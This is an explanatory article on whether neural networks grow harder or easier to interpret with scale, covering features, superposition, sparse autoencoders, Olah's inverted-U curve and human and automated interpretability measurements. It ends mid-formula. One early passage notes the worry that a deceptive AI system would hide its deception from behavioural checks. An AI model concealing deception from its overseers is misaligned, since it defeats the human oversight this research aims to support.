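# Whether neural networks become harder or easier to understand as they scale

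## What it means to understand a network, and what scale changes

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers automatically, adjusting them repeatedly until the network does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. The largest language models now have trillions of parameters. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that aims to explain what a trained network computes internally, in terms a person can follow.

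Neural networks have grown enormously since the field began, and researchers disagree about whether growth makes them harder or easier to understand. Some think networks become more opaque as they get larger and more capable, because they have more parts and may come to rely on distinctions for which people have no words. Others think small networks are more confusing because they lack the room or the ability to form clean concepts, while larger networks form concepts closer to those people use. Some researchers combine the two views in an inverted-U curve, in which networks become easier to understand as they grow more capable, and then harder.

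Dario Amodei, who heads Claude's developer Anthropic, described a "race between interpretability and model intelligence" in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that developers cannot rule out deception by watching behaviour alone, since a deceptive system would be good at concealing it. He also argued that opacity keeps AI out of some uses, such as mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but worried that extremely powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If networks become harder to understand as they grow, interpretability research will have to advance faster to keep pace with them.

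### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. This list begins the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel, because layers communicate through it and it does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of entries per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

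The network alternates between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream to another's, which is how "Dallas" can affect the prediction that follows "is". MLP layers consist of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream at one token and passes it through a simple non-linear function to produce a single number, its activation. It then adds that activation times one fixed vector to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If x is the stream, a₁, a₂, … are the activations and v₁, v₂, … are the fixed vectors, the layer replaces x with x + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's stream into a probability for every possible next token, and "Austin" should have the highest.

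Anyone who has the weights can repeat every one of these steps exactly and still not know why the answer was "Austin". In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compared the weights to a compiled program, which no longer contains the names its programmers gave to things. An instruction such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight determines how strongly one activation affects another, but it can't be interpreted without knowing what both activations represent. Olah's talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* brings out one way in which networks are harder to understand than ordinary software. Training goes straight from an objective to the weights, so there was never any source code to recover.

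Researchers also cannot try every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. But the weights are a finite description of what the network does on all of them. Olah took some comfort in knowing that people eventually manage to reverse engineer very large programs, including operating systems, though he expected networks to be at least as hard.

### The pieces researchers look for

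Researchers hope to break the activations into pieces that each mean something. These pieces are usually called features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, and in the simplest case it is one neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for features in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 and found neurons that detect curves, floppy ears and wheels.

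"Feature" is hard to define more precisely, and the choice of definition can prejudge the question about scale. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, so an arbitrary mixture of cat and car qualifies as much as cat does. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a network has discovered and people have not, and makes features legible at every size by definition. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards the third, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. The third definition also assumes that a large enough network will separate concepts cleanly, which is one of the two answers in dispute.

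Many neurons don't correspond to a single feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make a network harder to understand. Olah and colleagues pointed out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the link between them amounts to 25 connections that can't be considered one at a time.

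The standard explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. To show that this can happen, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. But neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a fully active feature makes each neighbour appear nearly a third active. If features are rare, they seldom interfere with each other, and a non-linear step can filter out the weak false signals.

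A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the resulting regime, in which a network has far more features than neurons, but the number of features active at any moment is far smaller than the number of neurons. How much this happens in real networks is a separate question. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, has argued that the field misread its original examples and that most neurons are readable as they are.

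If superposition holds, neurons mix features together, and researchers need a way to separate them. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, for example, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) rewrote each list of 768 activations from image models using 38 entries from a dictionary of 7,680. In a language model, an entry can be subtle. Amodei mentions one for "genres of music that express discontent".

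A linear probe starts with a property the researcher picks in advance, such as whether a sentence is in French or English. The researcher collects the network's activations on labelled examples of both and fits a weighted sum that tells them apart. Success shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Probes are also limited to the properties researchers think to test.

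A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. InceptionV1, for example, has a car detector that combines wheels in the lower part of its field of view with windows in the upper part. For the Dallas prompt, Anthropic's researchers traced a circuit in which a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

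### Four quantities that can move apart

Two researchers can both say that larger networks are easier to understand, or harder, and mean different things. They could be referring to any of four properties. Legibility of parts is how easily a person or an AI system can say what a single neuron, feature or circuit does. The amount to explain is how many parts and mechanisms an explanation would have to cover, whether of the whole network or of one output. Coverage is the share of the network's computation that existing explanations account for. Effort is the human or machine labour needed to produce those explanations.

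The clarity of a network's parts and the share of the network a team can understand need not rise or fall together. Suppose one network has 1,000 equally important parts, and its successor has 100,000, each clearer than those in the first. A team with 1,000 working hours could spend an hour on each part of the first network, but only 36 seconds on each part of the second.

| | Small network | Large network |
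|---|---|---|
| Parts | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours needed per part | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of studied parts the team can describe correctly | 60% | 90% |
| Parts described after 1,000 hours | 600 | 1,800 |
| Coverage after 1,000 hours | 60% | 1.8% |
| Hours needed to study every part | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Parts that would still resist description | 400 | 10,000 |

Researchers who sampled parts and graded the descriptions would correctly conclude that the large network is more legible. But a safety auditor who needs to know that it contains nothing dangerous would be much worse off, because the parts that nobody can describe now outnumber all the parts of the small network ten to one. If an AI system then took over and worked through all 100,000 parts overnight with the same success rate, coverage would jump to 90 percent without any change to the network's weights.

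The table gives the number of parts but not how they interact. The number of possible pairs of parts grows from about half a million to five billion. Most of those pairs may be irrelevant, but someone has to find out which ones. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, raises the same difficulty: even after a very large model is broken down into understandable pieces, it is unclear how to get from the pieces to the model as a whole.

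Real networks show a similar split. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, switched off the least active neurons on each token and counted how many had to stay on to keep the rise in the model's prediction error within 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the 270-million-parameter model to 21.5 percent in the 27-billion-parameter model. The number needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000, because the larger model has 36 times as many neurons. In the other three families of conventional design, the share also fell while the number rose, though only 1.4-fold in Granite. These figures measure how much there is to explain, but not whether a person could say what any of those neurons does.

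Coverage is harder to quantify. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Those figures imply coverage of at most about 3 percent. But the billion is an estimate, and the share of features found is only a proxy for the share of computation understood.

### What else changes when a network grows

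Scale means the number of parameters in a network, along with the amount of data and compute used to train it. Capability means what the network can do. The two usually rise together, but a small recent model can outperform a large old one. Developers also tend to change the architecture and training method when they build a bigger model. A difference in legibility between an old small model and a new large one could therefore come from scale, capability, architecture, or training method.

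Training method alone can make a considerable difference to how interpretable a network is. Colin and colleagues showed 377 people examples of what activates a feature, then asked them to click where it would be active in a new image. Chance was a score of 50. A standard image model trained on labelled pictures scored 86, while four models of matching size trained by newer methods scored between 71 and about 80. By comparison, the larger of the two label-trained models scored about 6 points higher than the smaller. They found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any task they examined, but with six models they could have detected only a very strong one. Cammarata makes the most striking claim about architecture, that design changes at fixed size and on the same data turned the last layer of InceptionV1 from nearly unreadable to almost wholly readable.

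A model's general capability can also affect the measurement itself. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) tested how well models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, with a small trained add-on, could describe topics encoded in their own activations. The larger models did better, but this alone proves little because larger models do better at nearly everything. The study therefore included a baseline in which each model described the same topics from general knowledge, without using their names. Performance on this baseline levelled off at a middle size while self-interpretation improved faster, which suggests a gain beyond general competence. Few comparisons across model sizes include such a check.

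How interpretability is measured can also change which network ranks higher. An older test showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a neuron and asked which of two new images would activate it too. People scored 83 percent on ResNet-50, an older type of image network, and 80 percent on the transformer ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues reran the test with nearly all the useful information removed, scores should have dropped to 50 percent, the level of chance. Instead, people scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 on ViT-B/32, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. Measured from those baselines, ViT-B/32 ranks higher, with a gain of about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

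Automated scores for features can also depend on how the scoring is done. Usually one language model writes a description of a feature and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model writing the descriptions and the wording, and compared the effect with that of swapping one SAE for another. On one common score, for a model of 160 million parameters, the random draw accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the choice of SAE for less than 7 percent. Averages over many features were more stable than the scores of individual features, which makes comparisons of whole models somewhat more reliable. But changing the text alone moved the average on that same score between 0.57 and 0.71, so a gap of that size between papers on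 models of different sizes could be an artefact of their pipelines.

Results can even depend on which layer researchers examine. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into likely next words, revealed almost nothing at layer 7 of a 16-layer model and far more at layers 14 and 15. Larger models usually have more layers, so it isn't obvious which layers to compare across models of different sizes.

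A clean test would therefore train one architecture on the same data at several sizes and apply the same measuring tool to every model at comparable depths. It would also train each size more than once, since runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce different results. The closest public approximation is the suite of language models introduced in *Pythia* (2023), which share an architecture and were trained on data in the same order. Its ten main models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), the five smallest sizes each come in ten versions with different random seeds. The larger sizes do not, and *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) notes that the two smallest models were trained on a different version of the data. The suite also stops at 12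 billion parameters, a size the strongest models passed long ago.

It is hard to keep the tool the same across model sizes, because an SAE can bias the comparison whether its dictionary is fixed or grows with the model. A fixed dictionary may be adequate for a small model but have far too few entries for a large one. If the dictionary grows, as it did in the study by Colin and colleagues, the larger model is studied with a larger tool.

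*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) comes close to the ideal design. It trained matched families of models across a thousandfold range of compute and scored them on the same four interpretability measures, all of which improved with scale. But these models have a built-in module that ties their activations to human concepts, which ordinary networks lack.

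## Theory: the inverted-U curve and the explanations offered for it

The inverted-U curve comes from a graph that Chris Olah drew for a talk in about 2017. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which Olah called "pretty accurate" in the comments. The graph plots how easy a model is to interpret against the model's strength. Olah drew the curve from experience and did not fit it to data.

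The curve starts high, with models as simple as linear regression, where each coefficient shows how much one input counts. It then drops into a "valley of confused abstractions", where models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models get stronger, their concepts become crisper, and the curve climbs to a second peak at around human-level performance. Olah expected it to fall again after that, because the concepts of still stronger models would remain crisp but become alien to people.

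The whole curve therefore has two peaks. The inverted U is the part that rises from the valley between them to the second peak and then falls. Most of the argument is about this part, because simple models such as linear regression are already easy to understand.

The curve's two declines have different causes. In the valley there may be no tidy concepts to find, whereas in the final decline the concepts are tidy but unfamiliar. When a commenter asked Olah where he would put AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, he replied that he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions human players lack. He hoped people could understand them with effort, and he expected the abstractions in the final decline to be very useful once mastered but increasingly hard to master. On this reading, interpretability falls there mainly because understanding takes more effort. Hubinger suspected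 that the final decline appears only because the curve assumes people work unaided. With help from AI systems, he thought, interpretability might level off or keep rising.

### The evidence behind the curve

In a later comment on the LessWrong forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah wrote that "people shouldn't take this graph too seriously" and that he had only ever meant it as a vague intuition. He did think that some models get harder to understand and then easier, and he listed examples.

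The first is a network with no hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. It has one weight per pixel for each digit, so a person can display the weights as ten pictures and see which pixels count for or against each digit. Adding a single hidden layer makes the network very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are perhaps slightly easier to understand on MNIST and similar small images. AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom in 2012, is noticeably easier, and people can interpret quite a few of its neurons. InceptionV1, from 2014, is easier still.

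Olah called these observations qualitative and unsystematic. The examples also differ in more than size. The datasets get harder, from digits to photographs of a thousand kinds of object, and the architectures change. In the last step the model gets smaller, since InceptionV1 has roughly a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet, though it is more accurate. At most, the examples show that interpretability rose with capability. The rise may have stopped there. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found none of its nine models easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

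Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, reviewed Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared and thought the evidence for the second peak was weak. He wrote that image classifiers seem to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to be confident of this without knowing how the network constructs them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most strongly activates a neuron, they get bizarre, unrecognizable pictures, which suggests that they don't know what the neuron represents.

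Filan's other objection would hold even if a network's concepts were entirely human. People find human concepts easy to understand, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. A network could likewise have concepts that anyone would recognise once they were pointed out, but in a form that nobody can extract. Filan's example was Go. Players had learned a good deal from the moves and win estimates of superhuman programs, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about the game from the programs' internals. He wasn't sure whether this was for lack of trying. Researchers have since run experiments that try to learn from the internals of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor.

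### Why middling networks might be hard to read

Olah offered several explanations for the pattern he had noticed, and suspected that a mix of them caused it. The original idea was that weak models cannot express the true concepts and use a jumble of bad heuristics, which is more complicated than the right answer.

Overfitting is another possible explanation. A network overfits when it memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. The networks that recognise photographs may be clearer simply because their dataset is harder to memorise. If so, a larger network trained on the same small dataset could be less clear.

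Superposition might also explain why the later image models are easier to understand, if they happen to store fewer features in overlapping directions. Overfitting and superposition could reinforce each other, because a feature that detects one memorised example is almost never active, and rarely active features are the easiest to superpose. An overfitted network might then be hard to understand because its memorised features overlap, even if each of them would make sense alone.

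Finally, the pattern might be specific to vision models, or to the particular models Olah had studied. He thought language models were quite different because their features tend to be active much more rarely than those of image models, and he considered superposition the main obstacle to understanding them.

### One-layer transformers

The LessWrong post reproduces an exchange in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave a counterexample from language. He said that single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, which is "completely unlike images", where tiny models are very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that this was consistent with the curve, since one-layer transformers could be on the first peak and today's large models still in the valley. Another commenter suggested that every language model so far had gone deeper into the valley.

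That reply shows how little the curve rules out. Without an independent way to place a model on the horizontal axis, someone can explain a fall in interpretability by saying either that the model is entering the valley or that it has passed the second peak. Nanda had a more specific guess. He had also found it easy to interpret a tiny network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. He suspected that discrete inputs, such as numbers or text, lend themselves to clean, logical algorithms, while an image model has to use many of its parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful.

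Even a very small model can be hard to understand. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) rewrites a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between parts that people can interpret, such as tokens and learned features. These connections all pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so they interfere with one another. For instance, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

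Removing the least influential 70 percent of these connections barely affected the model's predictions, but nearly half of those in a random sample helped on average. Turner and colleagues estimated that keeping 90 percent of the total benefit would require 2.4 percent of the connections, or about 8 million, nearly three times the model's parameter count.

Even smaller networks can be hard to understand by a strict enough standard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, asks whether researchers can work out a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. For a 10-parameter network, the researchers derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate.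 The largest network they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also worked hard on one with 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, but they could not work out the denser connections of most of the other neurons. The height of the first peak therefore depends heavily on what counts as understanding.

Another commenter on the LessWrong post suggested changing the vertical axis to the total capability that researchers understand. By this measure a tiny transformer scores low even if researchers understand nearly all of it, because it does very little. The curve might then regain its shape for language models. As models scale, the amount understood could rise while the share understood falls towards zero, in which case both camps could be right, but about different quantities.

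### The argument under Wentworth's update

The same disagreement came up in the comments on the alignment researcher John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2024 Update*. One commenter said the "word on the street" was that more interpretability techniques work on bigger and smarter language models, presumably because their representations are more structured. Another replied that this was not at all obvious and that they would weakly bet on larger models being harder to interpret, even setting aside their additional capabilities to study.

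A third explanation compares models to cliffs. Climbing tools might work better on large cliffs, but small cliffs are still easier to climb because the routes are shorter and less technical. Similarly, a technique could produce cleaner results on a large model even though explaining the whole model takes far more work.

Participants in this discussion also distinguished size from capability. One expected that, of two models with the same capability, the larger would have less superposition and so be easier to interpret. Another thought interpretability worked best within a range of capability. Below about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, models are too primitive for human intuitions to apply. At the top of the range, the tools need more time and computing power, and wider models may also learn exponentially more features, some of them increasingly fine-grained. The predictions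 of less superposition and exponentially more features both follow from the geometry of high-dimensional space, although they sound contradictory.

### What width does to superposition

The width of a network, m, is the number of entries in the list of activations under study, such as the residual stream. Suppose the network gives each feature a random direction of length 1. The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. We can rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, which makes the overlap equal to the first entry, v₁, of the second direction. Since v₁² + v₂² + … + v_m² = 1 and the entries all have the same distribution, the average of v₁² is 1/m. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√m, or 0.031 at a width of 1,024 and 0.008 at a width of 16,384.

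If k unrelated features are active with equal strength, their random overlaps add up to a false signal of about √(k/m) on any other feature. With 50 active features, that is 0.22 at the smaller width and 0.055 at the larger. But if the wider network has 800 features active at once, the false signal is back to 0.22. So a wider network can have cleaner features, more features active at once, or some of each.

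In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this geometry to explain why larger language models make better predictions. They adapted the compress-and-recover toy network of Elhage and colleagues, adding a setting that controls the amount of superposition. Under weak superposition, the network represented only the most common features and used extra width to represent more of them. Under strong superposition, it represented all the features with overlaps, and its error fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. About m²/2 features could be close to mutually perpendicular, and the rest had larger overlaps.

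Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that scores possible next tokens. The mean squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the prediction error that depends on model size fell as m to the power of −0.91. They concluded that real language models are in the strong regime.

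This is decent evidence that interference falls as models get wider, though random directions would produce the same 1/m pattern. It cannot show whether wider models have more features, because a vocabulary doesn't grow as a model learns more. Liu and colleagues also noted that models seem to have grown mainly in depth between 70 and 700 billion parameters, which doesn't reduce overlaps.

### Less interference, more features

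Greater width reduces the interference between any two features, but it also makes room for more features to read. If a network can tolerate overlaps of up to 0.2 between feature directions, a standard probability argument shows that a network of width m has room for at least e^(0.01m) of them. That is about 28,000 directions at a width of 1,024 and about 10⁷¹ at a width of 16,384. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows that a network can both represent an exponential number of features and read them back out with simple weighted sums.

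No network needs 10⁷¹ features, and the number it can use depends on how many are active at once. Elhage and colleagues used a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements. To recover n features of which at most k are active, the width must be at least proportional to k log(n/k). If k stays fixed as the network grows, n can rise exponentially with width. But if each feature is active on a fixed fraction of inputs, k rises in proportion to n, and the number of features can grow only in proportion to width. A network 16 times as wide would then hold up to 16 times as many features, the same number per dimension.

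Neither case establishes what larger networks will do, because the features they add may be rarer than the ones they already have. Elhage and colleagues gave themselves as an example. Language models contain information about several of them, although their names probably appear far less than once per million tokens. In one of the group's experiments, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Every neuron dealt with a single feature when each feature was active at least 30 percent of the time, but every neuron was highly polysemantic when each feature was active one time in a thousand.

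A wider network has more room for features, but if it uses that room for ever rarer features, its neurons could remain just as mixed. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear with enough scale, affect a constant share of features, or increase. They also expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which switch on only a few blocks of neurons for each input and so can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Models of the same size could therefore have different amounts of superposition depending on their architecture.

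### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction for larger models | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling limits | Features get clearer as capability rises towards human level | Stronger models are no clearer than weak ones, even well below human level |
| Alien concepts | Beyond human level, features remain crisp but people struggle to name them | Features stay easy to name on tasks where the model far outperforms people |
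| Overfitting | Clarity depends on having enough varied data, and extra parameters alone do not help | More data makes no difference at a given size |
| Superposition | Neurons get clearer only if width grows faster than the demand for features | On a task with a known, fixed set of features, widening the network never separates its neurons |
| Quirks of vision | Clarity can rise with strength in image models without doing so in language models | Both kinds of model follow the same curve |
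| Growing capacity | There are more features to find, however clear each one is | The number of features levels off while width and capability keep rising |

If Cammarata is right that most neurons were readable all along, there is much less for superposition to explain. If not, superposition is hard to distinguish from modelling limits, because a larger and more capable network could become clearer under either explanation. Researchers could separate the two by varying one thing at a time, for example by training a network for longer without changing its width. Its features should become clearer as its ability improves if the main problem is modelling limits, but its neurons could become more mixed if the main problem is superposition, because the network would fit more rare features into the same space.

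## Direct measurements of interpretability across model sizes

Some researchers have compared interpretability scores for networks of different sizes. In ordinary image networks, the scores have not risen consistently with size. Two groups that trained language models specifically to be readable did find improvements with size, though one of them enlarged its networks in an unusual way.

### Predicting what activates a neuron

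In 2023, Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel compared nine image networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested individual neurons or, in convolutional networks, individual channels. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter to different parts of the image.

For each neuron, the researchers searched ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for the images that activated it most and least. A participant saw nine strongly activating images on one side and nine weakly activating ones on the other. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the neuron strongly. This is easy if the neuron detects dog faces, for example, but if the images have no visible theme, the participant has to guess and will be right half the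 time.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel drew 84 neurons at random from each network and had 30 people judge each one. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some networks had trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. People chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network, and few of the differences between networks were statistically significant. They did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet classification ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret.

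A score of 80 percent overstates how well people understood these neurons, because the two new photographs came from the ends of the neuron's range. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, starting with ones at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply, and the neurons that had been easiest to interpret did not reliably remain so. People had learned to recognise what activates a neuron most strongly, but they understood much less about how it responds to other images. Colin and colleagues later showed that people can also earn some of the points by ruling out the wrong answer.

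The test samples 84 neurons from each network, whatever its size, so it measures how easy individual neurons are to understand but doesn't measure how much there is to explain. It also treats the neuron as the natural unit to study, so the neurons of a larger network that stored perfectly clear features in overlapping directions would still score badly.

### Replacing the participants with a formula

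Testing every neuron in GoogLeNet this way would have cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), therefore replaced the participants with a program. It uses a model of image similarity that others had trained to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike. For each of the two new photographs, the program takes the average similarity to the strongly activating images and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If the results are d₁ for the correct photograph and d₂ for the other, the estimated chance of a correct choice is

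p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(d₁ − d₂))),

where α is a constant that the researchers tuned on 5 percent of the neurons people had judged. A neuron's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs. Language-model neurons have a rough counterpart in the explanation score, which requires a written description as well.

The formula's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single neurons, where noise in the human data limits any method to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues used the formula to pick the easiest and hardest neurons in two networks before anyone had judged them, and the judgments of 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

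"Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans" used an automated measure to score the interpretability of more than 70 million neurons in 835 image networks. Doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable neurons, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6. This correlation is with accuracy rather than size, and the networks also differed in architecture and training data. The best neurons scored around 0.95 in nearly every network, so the averages differed mainly because some networks had more neurons that were hard to interpret.

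Making layers wider may still make them easier to interpret. Wider layers tended to score higher, as expected if extra width reduces superposition. But Zimmermann and colleagues cautioned that width may be correlated with other properties, such as a layer's depth in the network.

They also followed a single network, ResNet-50, through 100 passes over its training data. This is close to the experiment that could separate modelling limits from superposition. The average score rose sharply to about 0.93 during the first pass, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy kept improving.

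The decline counts against modelling limits and fits superposition, but there is another explanation. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A complex detector could score badly without being polysemantic, because the images that activate it need not look alike. For example, a neuron that responded to anything found in a kitchen would be easy to describe in words but hard to match by appearance. The untrained network also scored above chance, apparently because its neurons responded to colour. Colin and colleagues separately tested whether people can describe a feature accurately, to capture what picture matching misses.

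### Heat maps of single decisions

A heat map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a network's decision. It explains one output and doesn't describe any neuron. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested whether larger networks produce better heat maps. It compared 11 models from three families, with between 7 million and 303 million parameters, on photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. Each dataset includes masks that outline the animal or the diseased area in some or most of its images. Cedro and Chlebus trained or fine-tuned every model three times from different random starting points and made heat maps with five methods.

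Two metrics measured the overlap between heat map and mask. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the heat map's K highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels the mask covers. Dual-polarity precision also counts negative evidence, meaning evidence against the decision. It averages the share of positive evidence inside the mask and the share of negative evidence outside it. For methods that produce both kinds of evidence, a random heat map scores about 0.5 on this metric.

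Cedro and Chlebus tested the effect of size 90 times, once for each combination of three model families, three datasets, five methods and two scores. They found no significant difference in 48 tests. The largest model in the family scored best in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the remaining 31. Most of the significant differences were small.

But this is weak evidence about scale, because the heat maps were poor at every model size, and a method that barely works on any model cannot show which models are easier to explain. A random heat map would have a rank accuracy equal to the share of the image inside the mask. That share averages 30 percent for the pets, and the scores there ranged from 29 to 46 percent. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the mask covers 1.4 percent of the image, the scores ranged from about 1 to 3 percent. The precision scores of the three methods that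 use pixel-level gradients stayed close to 0.5 throughout.

Low overlap may also arise because the heat map doesn't show what the network used, or because the network didn't use what a doctor would. For example, a network might diagnose a collapsed lung from something outside the marked area, such as a medical device, and an accurate heat map would then score badly.

### Language models with a built-in concept module

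Studies of ordinary networks test whether interpretability improves with scale by itself. Guide Labs and OpenAI have examined whether developers can preserve or improve it by training for it, and what trade-offs that involves. Such training could work even if scale alone does not improve interpretability. Cammarata's earlier retraining of InceptionV1 suggested that design can change a network's readability without changing its size.

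Guide Labs, which develops such models and so has an interest in the result, reported its experiments in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Before it scores the possible next tokens, a Guide Labs model splits its final list of activations, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 named concepts, u is a similar sum for a larger set of unnamed concepts that the model discovers, and ε is the remainder. The last step of the model is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. An AI pipeline labelled the training text with the named concepts, and the model learned to detect them while learning to predict text.

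This makes the final step readable, but not the transformer layers that compute h. The module can show that a concept raised a word's score without showing how the network computed the concept's relevance.

Guide Labs used four measures of interpretability:

- Concept loss is the error in predicting which named concepts occur in a passage. Nearly all of the 33,000 are absent from any given passage, so even a crude predictor can have a loss close to zero.
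- Independence loss is the average squared covariance between the entries of k and those of u, up to a constant factor. It is low when the named and unnamed parts carry separate information. But it also falls if the entries merely get smaller, because it is a covariance and not a correlation.
- Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts. If the three parts contribute K, U and E, it equals (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|). Unnamed concepts count in full, so a high value doesn't mean that people can read the explanation.
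- Concept alignment is a rating from 1 to 5, given by a language model, of how well a concept's name fits the words that its vector promotes.

The first three correspond closely to quantities that training optimises. Larger models generally do better at what they are trained on, so their improvement on these three is less surprising. Alignment has no training target of its own, so its improvement is more informative.

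Guide Labs trained models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets, in two designs. One predicts the next token, as most language models do, and the other, called a diffusion model, fills in masked tokens. They then fitted each measure m to the amount of training compute C:

m = e ± A·C^(−β),

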